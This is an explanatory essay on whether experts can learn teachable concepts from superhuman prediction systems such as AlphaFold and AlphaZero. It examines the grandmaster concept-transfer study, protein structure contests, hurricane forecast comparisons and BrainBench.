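# Superhuman scientific prediction that yields no teachable concepts

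## What AlphaFold predicts and what it leaves unexplained

Some AI systems predict natural phenomena more accurately than specialist scientists. Many are predictive models, programs that learn from data to output an answer, such as a forecast, a diagnosis or the shape of a molecule, but are not required to explain it. The best known is AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions, but it is much less clear whether they can learn anything from it that would make them better at predicting shapes themselves. The same doubt applies to models of the weather, planetary motion and medical images.

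### One protein, from sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds, and what the protein does in a cell depends on the folded shape. Biologists can read the order of the residues easily, but measuring the shape can take months or years.

ORF8 is a 121-residue protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. Flower, Buffalo and colleagues (2020), in *Structure of SARS-CoV-2 ORF8, a rapidly evolving immune evasion protein*, determined its shape from how its crystals scattered X-rays. The shape was hard to predict because ORF8 evolves fast, its counterpart in the earlier SARS virus shares less than 20% of its sequence, and no protein of known shape resembled it closely enough to serve as a template. It became a target in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict shapes that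 laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) later described in full in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

AlphaFold starts from the order of the residues in a protein. It searches databases of billions of sequences for related proteins, then lines up their sequences so that each column shows the residues at the same position. This is called a multiple sequence alignment. It helps because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together, an idea that *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) places at the root of such methods. If a mutation makes one residue bulkier, for example, another mutation that makes its neighbour smaller may restore the fit. Two columns that vary together therefore suggest that the two residues touch,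 even when they are far apart along the chain.

AlphaFold relies heavily on these hints. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and that sequences beyond about 100 added little. For ORF8, the automatic search was not quite enough. According to the team's contest slides, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), people added five more sequences by hand and tried extra models until they found one with high confidence.

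The program keeps a table alongside the alignment, with one row and one column for every residue. The contest's version of ORF8 was 106 residues long, so its table had 106 × 106 = 11,236 cells, each holding a list of numbers about how one residue relates to another. A stack of 48 processing blocks then revises both the table and the alignment. Each block updates the table with evidence from the alignment about which positions vary together, and the table influences how the program weighs the alignment.

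Part of the revision is geometry. Distances between any three points *i*, *j* and *k* obey the triangle inequality:

*d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k)*

If residue 10 lies 6 ångströms from residue 50 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and residue 50 lies 5 ångströms from residue 90, then residues 10 and 90 cannot be more than 11 ångströms apart. The cells in AlphaFold's table of residue pairs hold learned numbers rather than distances, but the designers arranged the updates in triangles, so that the values for two sides are used to update the third. This pushes the table towards a description that a solid object could satisfy.

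A second part of the network turns the table into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each residue as a rigid piece that can move independently. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network shifts and turns them over several rounds. It lets the chain break during these rounds, which makes it easier to adjust every region at once. The whole network then takes the result as input and runs again, for four passes in total.

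To see how AlphaFold's predictions develop, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate read-out for each of the network's 48 blocks. Four passes through the network produced 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a transporter protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, the network kept rearranging the pieces through nearly its full depth.

AlphaFold outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, plus a confidence score for each residue. The score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the predicted distances around that residue will match the measured ones. AlphaFold's submitted structure for ORF8 scored 87.0 out of 100 on the contest's own accuracy scale.

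### Three problems called "protein folding"

A picture caption in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) says that AI recently solved "the protein folding problem". Jumper and colleagues had made a narrower claim, about the structure prediction component of that problem. The difference matters because biologists have long used the name for at least three questions. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) takes the usual division from a 2008 review by Ken Dill and co-workers: what final shape a given sequence will take, which forces make that shape the stable one, and what path the chain takes to get there.

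AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, a problem that Bustamante and colleagues call largely solved. Randolph's August 2026 article, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, likewise describes the system's original task as largely accomplished. But disordered proteins have no single shape to predict, and *AI and the problems of protein folding* puts their share at around 30% of all proteins in human cells.

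On the forces, RNA shows what a good explanation would look like. RNA is a chain molecule too, and simple pairing rules between its units produce local structures such as helices and loops, which then pack together. Bustamante and colleagues write its energy as a sum of three terms:

*E = E(local structure) + E(packing) + E(coupling between the two)*

In proteins, one cannot work out the local structure first and the packing afterwards, because whether a stretch of chain holds a particular local form depends on what it ends up packed against. That method works when the term coupling local structure to packing is by far the smallest, but in proteins this term is too large to neglect. Biochemists know that water-repelling residues cluster in the interior and help to hold the protein together, but also that this is not enough to fix one shape. Almost seven decades of work have produced no general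 code.

AlphaFold has not supplied the folding code, the rules by which forces between atoms determine a protein's structure. Its only explicit force calculation comes at the end, to correct atoms that clash or bonds that bend too far, and Jumper and colleagues report that this step does not improve accuracy. The trained network could still contain something equivalent to knowledge of the forces, since it builds hydrogen bonds well without having been given a formula for scoring them. But a biologist does not get that knowledge from the predicted coordinates of a protein such as ORF8.

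*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more generous, proposing that AlphaFold 2 is a better-reduced description of folding than the best physical theories. Simulation from physics remains infeasible for proteins of more than about 50 amino acids, while AlphaFold 2 needs only seconds or minutes and far fewer calculations. AlphaFold 2 does map sequence to shape with less computation, but that does not by itself make folding easier for a person to understand, and the paper leaves a better grasp of the network's mechanics to future work.

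AlphaFold does not explain how a protein chain reaches its folded shape. If each of ORF8's 121 residues could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^121 possible arrangements, about 5 × 10^57. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take vastly longer than the age of the universe, yet most proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this mismatch in the 1960s. There are two main explanations of how proteins avoid the search. In the funnel model, the chain moves towards lower energy by any of a huge number of routes. In the foldon model, it folds in units of some 20 to 30 residues, always in the same order. In experiments on the protein cytochrome c, the same intermediates appeared in the same sequence every time, which favours the foldon model, but Bustamante and colleagues still regard the dispute as open.

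The 192 intermediate structures are not stages of real folding, since no real chain starts with all its residues on one spot or breaks apart to rearrange itself. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, compared the pathways that several prediction programs generate with laboratory data on folding. The pathways gave some indication of whether a protein folds directly or through intermediates, but less than the chain's length did, and they were unrelated to measured folding speeds. A later review, *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2025), gives the scores as 0.56 to 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also notes that AlphaFold 2 was not included in the pathway runs, so the result counts less directly against AlphaFold than against similar programs.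 Griffié and colleagues reach the same conclusion on more general grounds, since a predicted structure gives the endpoint of folding but not the route, the speed or the range of shapes the protein passes through.

The Chemistry World opinion piece *Has the protein folding problem been solved?* complained that AlphaFold evades the folding problem more than it solves it. That is a fair criticism when it comes to explaining the forces that drive folding and the path a protein takes as it folds, but not when it comes to predicting structure, a real problem that had been open for 50 years.

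### Answers, concepts and skills

One thing an expert can take from a system like AlphaFold is an answer, such as the coordinates of the protein ORF8. An answer may save years of laboratory work, but it covers only one protein, and the biologist has to run the system again for the next.

A concept is a compact unit of knowledge that a person can be taught and can then apply to new cases. One example is that positions that vary together across related proteins are probably touching. Another is the rule that Chou and Fasman derived in 1974 by counting how often each amino acid appears in helices, the coiled stretches found in many proteins. A student with their figures can mark likely helices in a sequence that nobody has studied. The rule is of limited use for a protein like ORF8, whose core consists of two sheets, the other common local form. Helices depend mostly on neighbouring residues,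 whereas sheets bring together residues from distant parts of the chain. Nobody learned either concept from AlphaFold, because people had both before it existed, and its designers built the network to exploit the first.

A skill is an ability that comes with practice and that a person may be unable to put into words. Foldit, an online game in which volunteers fold proteins on a screen, set ORF8 as a puzzle in April 2020 (*Coronavirus ORF8 Prediction*). A player who gets good at such puzzles has a skill, whether or not it follows any rule. In principle, an expert could learn a skill from AlphaFold by repeatedly guessing protein shapes and checking them against its predictions. The test for both concepts and skills is what the expert can do on a new protein without AlphaFold. One person can explain a concept to another in an afternoon, but everyone who learns a skill has to practice.

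### Which kind of lead leaves something to teach

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a mind might surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, though according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, it need not be better or faster at the things people can do. Bostrom compares the gap between a quality superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and other animals.

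AlphaFold does one job, so it is not a superintelligence in any of these senses, but the distinction is still useful for a single task. If a system is merely faster than experts, they already have the ideas and lack only the time. If it does the work of a thousand colleagues, a colleague could explain each part of that work. A system is qualitatively superior at a task if it outperforms experts in a way that more time or more colleagues would not make up. Only then does it have something the experts lack, and only then does it make sense to ask whether they could be given it.

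By that definition, whether AlphaFold leads in speed or in quality depends on whom one compares it with. Flower and colleagues also determined the shape of ORF8, by experiment, so AlphaFold's advantage over them is mostly speed. Its advantage over specialists who must predict a shape from the sequence alone seems to be one of quality, since decades of effort by many competing groups had not closed the gap. This advantage doesn't reduce to speed even though a person with unlimited time and paper could do all of AlphaFold's arithmetic by hand, because that person would end up with the coordinates of one protein and no better idea of how to predict the shape of the next.

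A system's lead over experts can have a teachable part, which experts can acquire by learning from the system, and an opaque part, which they cannot, even if the system's answers are useful to them. Part of the lead held by AlphaZero, a chess program also from DeepMind, is teachable, because grandmasters have studied its play and learned from it. AlphaFold 2's lead can be classed as opaque only provisionally, because nobody has yet drawn a new folding concept from the system, and that is weak evidence that it contains none. A system can also be hard to learn from without being ahead. The review *SARS-CoV-2 ORF8 and SARS-CoV ORF8ab*, written before the CASP14 results, lists an earlier version of AlphaFold, which was also a neural network, among the tools that had failed on ORF8.

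| | Experts can learn what it does | Experts cannot, as far as anyone has shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Ahead of experts** | AlphaZero at chess, in part | AlphaFold 2, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence |
| **Not ahead of experts** | Chou and Fasman's 1974 rule for spotting helices | The earlier AlphaFold, on ORF8 |

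## How the concept-transfer test works

A concept-transfer test measures whether experts can learn something from a system that outperforms them. Researchers extract an idea from the system, teach it to experts, and check whether the experts then do better on cases they have not seen. The most ambitious example so far used AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters, and was meant to meet a standard that dates from the 1980s.

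### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 the British computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three increasingly strict criteria for machine learning. As Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues describe them in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), a system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also outputs what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a rule or a short logic program. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it can also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the same data alone.

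AlphaFold meets the weak criterion but not the strong one, since it outputs coordinates and confidence scores rather than rules. Programs from around 1990, described in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), met the strong criterion by learning readable rules for predicting a protein's local structure from its sequence. But a rule can be readable without being useful to its readers, and only the third criterion tests for usefulness.

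Muggleton and colleagues turned that third criterion into something one can measure. Let *S* be a group of people, *E* a set of examples, and *M(E)* the program that a learning system produces from those examples. They define *C(S, E)* as the average accuracy with which the people classify new cases after briefly studying the examples. *C(S, M(E))* is their average accuracy after briefly studying the program. The system has taught them something if

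*C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)*

The test must compare people taught by the machine with people who learn from the examples on their own. Suppose people classify 50% of cases correctly at first and 70% after a lesson from the machine. If a second group reaches 70% just by looking through the examples, the lesson added nothing. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the requirement that explanations improve people's performance on unseen cases compared with self-learning. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Lun Ai and colleagues found that some machine-learned theories left people worse at a game than those who had learned it unaided.

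### What AlphaZero knows and people do not

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero. They published a revised version in PNAS, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), which has the same method and main scores but adds raw counts and more caveats.

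*H* stands for everything people know about a domain, including the abilities that this knowledge gives them, and *M* stands for the machine's equivalent. *M ∩ H* is the knowledge they share, *H − M* is the knowledge found only in people, and *M − H* is the knowledge found only in the machine. The aim of the test is to find something in *M − H* and add it to *H*.

Chess suits this purpose because we know much of what *H* contains from centuries of play and study, and because ratings measure playing strength. *M* and *H* overlap a lot. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. There are also hints that *M* extends beyond *H*. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different network that plays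 at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. This doesn't prove that the deeper layers hold superhuman ideas, since they may store familiar ideas in a form that is harder to read.

Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: more raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. They call the second and third "superhuman knowledge" and set raw computation aside because it cannot be taught. Early chess engines, for example, relied on human chess knowledge and were superhuman because they could examine vastly more variations than any person, which a grandmaster cannot learn to do. AlphaZero also searches through variations, so some of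 its lead may come from computation too, but Schut and colleagues do not estimate how much.

### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to decide which moves and replies to explore further. The search produces one preferred line of play and many others that it explored and rated lower.

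For each position, every layer of AlphaZero's network produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in two late layers, each with 16,384 activations. They represented a concept as a vector *v* with one weight per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *v · z*, for how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations *z*. This method assumes that the network stores concepts as directions in the space of activations. This assumption has worked well in many other networks, but the method will miss any concept that AlphaZero stores differently.

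To find *v*, they compared the preferred line with a rejected one from the same starting position. Let *z⁺ₜ* be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z⁻ₜ* those after *t* moves of the rejected line. They then solved this problem:

*minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T*

*T* is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Making this sum small tends to set most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept compact. As written, the condition allows a vector of all zeros, so a usable version has to rule that out, for example by requiring the preferred line to score higher by some margin.

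Take a made-up case with three activations and a required margin of 1. One move into the preferred line, the activations are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), and one move into the rejected line, they are (0.1, 0.3, 0.5). The differences are 0.8, −0.1 and 0. The smallest total absolute weight that separates the two lines by the margin is 1.25, all of it on the first activation, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The concept is then whatever the first activation responds to.

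A single comparison like this could easily pick up an accident of the position, so Schut and colleagues required the same vector to work at every step of the preferred line, and against rejected lines that branched off one or more moves later. They skipped pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They reversed the inequality for plans that are good because of what they prevent, such as the loss of a piece, so that the vector represented something the preferred line avoids.

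The researchers also chose starting positions to favour advanced ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. Any idea behind such a disagreement is probably one the network learned late in training.

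A chess player can't learn from a list of 16,384 weights, so Schut and colleagues looked for other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. Each of these positions, which they call prototypes, makes a puzzle with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

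### Two filters

Schut and colleagues report that "some or many" of the vectors their search finds represent ideas that people already know or that apply to only one position. They used two filters to find the vectors worth showing to a grandmaster.

The teachability filter uses another network as the pupil. Schut and colleagues saved copies of AlphaZero at many points in its training, and for each concept they looked for a copy that could play chess but did not know the concept. They measured this by how often the student's favourite move matched the teacher's:

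*overlap = positions where student and teacher prefer the same move ÷ all positions tested*

The student was the latest copy with an overlap below 0.2. The researchers trained it on some of the concept's prototypes, adjusting its move probabilities towards the teacher's, and tested it on prototypes it had not seen. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

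Students learned a concept much faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student matched AlphaZero's moves as often as copies that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Even on random positions, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions, so they seem to have learned some general chess from the prototypes as well as the concept.

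The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts involved. In one of the two layers, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. In the other layer, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544.

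They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* directions found in human games, and again from *k* directions found in AlphaZero's games:

*novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions*

The error is the squared distance between the vector and its best reconstruction. If the human directions leave an error of 0.3 and AlphaZero's leave 0.2, the novelty score is 0.1. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every value of *k* tested. Passing shows that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but not that no person has ever thought of it, since an idea that players know but rarely get to use could also pass.

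The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 1.75% of the original candidates.

Many of the discarded vectors may have been known or trivial ideas, so the 97.6% discard rate does not show that 98% of AlphaZero's superhuman knowledge is unteachable. Schut and colleagues also attribute the rate to the rule for choosing a student, which requires a copy that disagrees with the teacher on more than 80% of the positions. A candidate could therefore be discarded before any student had tried to learn it. Passing the filters also does not show that a person could learn the concept, because a network may be able to learn patterns that nobody could keep in mind.

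### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters in the study held or had held world championship titles. Three of them worked on three concepts each and the fourth worked on four, for a total of 13. Each concept went to only one player, because Schut and colleagues could not tell in advance which concepts people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible.

In the first phase, the players tried to solve four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's continuation. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept, and gave no explanation in words. The players had limited time to learn the concepts, and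 Schut and colleagues think more time might have brought deeper insights.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero instead plays the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. This apparently pointless detour leaves Black's king slightly weaker. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still come out ahead. Without the black pawn's move, the same sacrifice loses. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues think the combination may be new. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

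All four grandmasters did better after the second phase:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 |

These counts come from the journal version. The preprint gives only percentages, and it lists the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. The 6-point gain reported for that player in the journal also fits 7 of 16. If the score was 7 of 16, the final total is 24 of 52, or 46%, which barely changes the result.

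AlphaZero scores 100% on these puzzles by definition, since its moves are the solutions. The players were 75 percentage points behind before the teaching and 53 behind after it. Teaching closed 22 of those 75 points, so the transfer share, the fraction of the gap between expert and system that teaching closes, was about 29%. This figure applies only to puzzles built from concepts that passed both filters, not to AlphaZero's whole lead at chess.

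### How strong the evidence is

With so few puzzles, luck could account for a good part of the gain. If each puzzle is independent of the others, the standard error of the difference between the two overall scores is

*√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 52 + 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 51) ≈ 0.092*

or about 9 percentage points. The gain of 22 points is 2.4 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 40 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true gain could be anything from slight to very large. The transfer share is just as uncertain, with an interval of roughly 8% to 51%.

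The result also depends heavily on one player. The first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles solved. Without that player, the overall score rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39. That gain of 16 percentage points has a standard error of 11 and could easily be chance.

Results on different puzzles are not fully independent, because a player may have a good or bad day and some concepts are harder than others. Treating each grandmaster as a single observation is one way to allow for differences between players, and it gives an average gain of 23 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 45.

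The journal version analyses the results by concept instead. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. The average is right (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error is too small to fit the other figures. Because gains come in whole puzzles, the least spread-out pattern that matches the reported results has five concepts up by two puzzles, three up by one, three unchanged and two down by one. Even this pattern gives a standard error of about 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 times its standard error, similar to the estimate from the individual puzzles.

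The study's biggest weakness is that it had no untaught comparison group. By the third phase, each player had already worked on at least 12 of these unusual puzzles and seen that the solutions were often quiet, odd-looking moves. They may then have started looking for odd moves and found more of them without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility in the journal version. They argue that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas and so are less easily primed than weaker players, but they have no data on how large the effect was. If untaught grandmasters would have gained 10 points from practice alone, the remaining 12 points would be only 1.3 standard errors above zero.

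Michie's third criterion requires this comparison. In the chess study, a suitable comparison group would have spent the second phase on the same puzzles without AlphaZero's lines. Another would have studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, as some of the student networks did. World-class grandmasters are hard to recruit, but Schut and colleagues could have used the same four players as their own comparison by teaching each player only half of their concepts and then testing that player on all of them. The results are consistent with AlphaZero being able to teach grandmasters something, but they do not show that it meets the ultra-strong criterion. The journal version describes the result as a proof of concept and calls for a larger study.

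It is also unclear what the players learned. Michie's ultra-strong criterion includes the strong one, which requires a system to output its knowledge in symbolic form. But nobody has written these concepts as rules that a person can read. Schut and colleagues offer rough descriptions, such as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies. They admit that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. The grandmasters may have grasped a concept, or they may have begun to pick up a skill they could not put into words. One way to find out would be to ask them to teach other players what they learned, without using AlphaZero's puzzles.

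## How far predictive models surpass experts

Extracting a concept from an AI system is worthwhile only if the system outperforms experts. Chess ratings show whether it does, but in science the answer depends on the comparison, which may be with an expert working unaided, an expert using the field's usual software, or another program. The most direct comparisons are in predicting protein shapes, hurricanes and the results of experiments.

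### Protein shapes

CASP, the contest in which AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of ORF8, began in 1994 because biologists could not tell which prediction methods worked. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some teams that reported successes may already have known the structures they were "predicting". The organisers therefore use only unpublished structures, including some that laboratories are still determining, and the assessors score the predictions without knowing which team submitted them.

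The usual score is GDT-TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds how far apart the two positions of each residue's central carbon atom are. If *P(d)* is the percentage of residues for which that distance is within *d* ångströms, then

*GDT-TS = (P(1) + P(2) + P(4) + P(8)) ÷ 4*

If a made-up protein has 100 residues, and a prediction places 60 of them within 1 ångström of the right position, 80 within 2, 90 within 4 and 98 within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) ÷ 4 = 82. Very roughly, a score of 20 means a largely random structure and 50 means the right overall shape. Above 80 the details are increasingly right, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as a structure built from experimental data.

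AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best prediction from any other team was below 60. The first AlphaFold also won its round, in 2018, but made the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins.

Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors in 2020, describe how a fellow assessor suspected that the anonymous team was either close to solving the problem or cheating. To find out which, they offered a protein from their own laboratory. They had X-ray data on it but had failed for almost a decade to solve its structure, so there was no answer to copy. AlphaFold 2's prediction scored around 80 and was good enough to let them do so from the X-ray data. The next-best predictions scored around 55 and were poor starting points.

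AlphaFold 2 competed in 2020 against specialists using the field's usual tools, which already included neural networks. For the protein from Lupas's laboratory, 11 teams submitted the output of a public prediction server run by the Chinese company Tencent as their best answer, a few of them with small changes. So the 2020 scores measure AlphaFold 2's lead over experts using the best rival software. Its lead over an unaided expert must be larger. In the first round, in 1994, even teams with computers made essentially random predictions for proteins with no known relative to copy from.

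Later CASP rounds reveal less about human experts' own ability, because the contestants now use AlphaFold themselves. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in the 2024 round, most teams predicting protein complexes (several molecules bound together) built on a version of AlphaFold. More than 30% of the complexes were very hard, and each team got only about a quarter of those right. Teams did much better on single proteins, where *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that they had not missed a single fold. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) see almost no room left to improve predictions of the path of the protein's backbone.

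The CASP organisers looked for harder problems for the 2026 round. CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible plateau and lists areas where deep learning still does badly, including antibodies bound to their targets and proteins with few known relatives. For RNA and DNA, neural networks were usually no better than older methods.

The 2026 contest drew 269 entrants, which CASP classes as 195 expert groups and 74 automatic servers. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins and for immune complexes. Its program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and keeps the best of the structures they produce. The team announced rankings rather than scores, so it is unclear how far ahead it was of the other programs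 and the people running them.

General-purpose AI has begun to compete with these specialised systems. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, which write and run their own software, to predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse when they could not. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

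### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center compares its forecasters with models every year. Every six hours, the forecasters predict the position of a storm's centre and the strength of its winds up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the agency measures how far each predicted position was from the actual one. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports these errors for the forecasters and for each model over the same set of forecasts. It counts only model output that forecasters could have had in time. When a model finishes too late, it uses the model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

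Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from data, and its entry is the average of many forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts entered a physics-based model, which solves the equations that govern the motion of the atmosphere. There was also a weighted consensus, which combines several models according to their past performance. These were the average errors in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km):

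| | Atlantic, 24 h | Atlantic, 72 h | Atlantic, 120 h | Eastern Pacific, 24 h | Eastern Pacific, 72 h | Eastern Pacific, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Hurricane Center forecasters | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Weighted consensus of models | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| European Centre, physics-based | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |

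In Atlantic forecasts made three days ahead, DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the forecasters' and 35% smaller than that of the European Centre's physics-based model. At five days, DeepMind had little or no lead over either. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind and the forecasters were level at one day, but DeepMind's error was 22% smaller at five days.

Cangialosi and colleagues call the Atlantic lead slight, which sounds odd for an 18% difference. They are using a different scale, called skill:

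*skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error*

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the behavior of past storms and the current storm's motion, but no data on the state of the atmosphere. Its error at three days was 293.5 nautical miles. Relative to that baseline, the forecasters have a skill of 72% and DeepMind 77%. DeepMind's lead looks small on this measure because both are far ahead of the baseline.

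DeepMind had no such lead in predicting wind strength. Its average error three days ahead in the Atlantic was 14.6 knots, the same as the forecasters', and in the eastern Pacific the forecasters were better at every time range.

One season is also a small sample. The three-day Atlantic figures come from 103 forecasts of only about 11 storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. The 2026 season makes luck a less likely explanation. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September DeepMind's track forecasts were again the most accurate of any public model, and were also more accurate than the Hurricane Center's. Those figures are preliminary and come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre.

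The expert forecasters see all the main models, and they began using AI forecasts as guidance during the 2025 season, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The official forecasts therefore probably reflect some of the AI's advantage. Forecasters without AI guidance might have been further behind.

### Results of experiments

Language models can also predict scientific results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built a test called BrainBench from summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. They made a second version of each summary that kept the background and methods but altered the result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases" or by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task was to pick the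 real version, so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers did not ask the language models for an answer. They measured each model's perplexity, which is how much a text surprises it:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log pᵢ)*

Here *t* is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave the *i*-th one after seeing those before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

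The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from the fifth of people who rated themselves most expert on the topic. Most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff, and they had ten years of experience on average.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had seen the real summaries in training. They also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and one with 774 million scored 72%. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were not just spotting clumsy wording in the edited summaries. But they could still have been picking up small mismatches between the new result and the rest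 of the summary, which is not quite the same as predicting an experiment.

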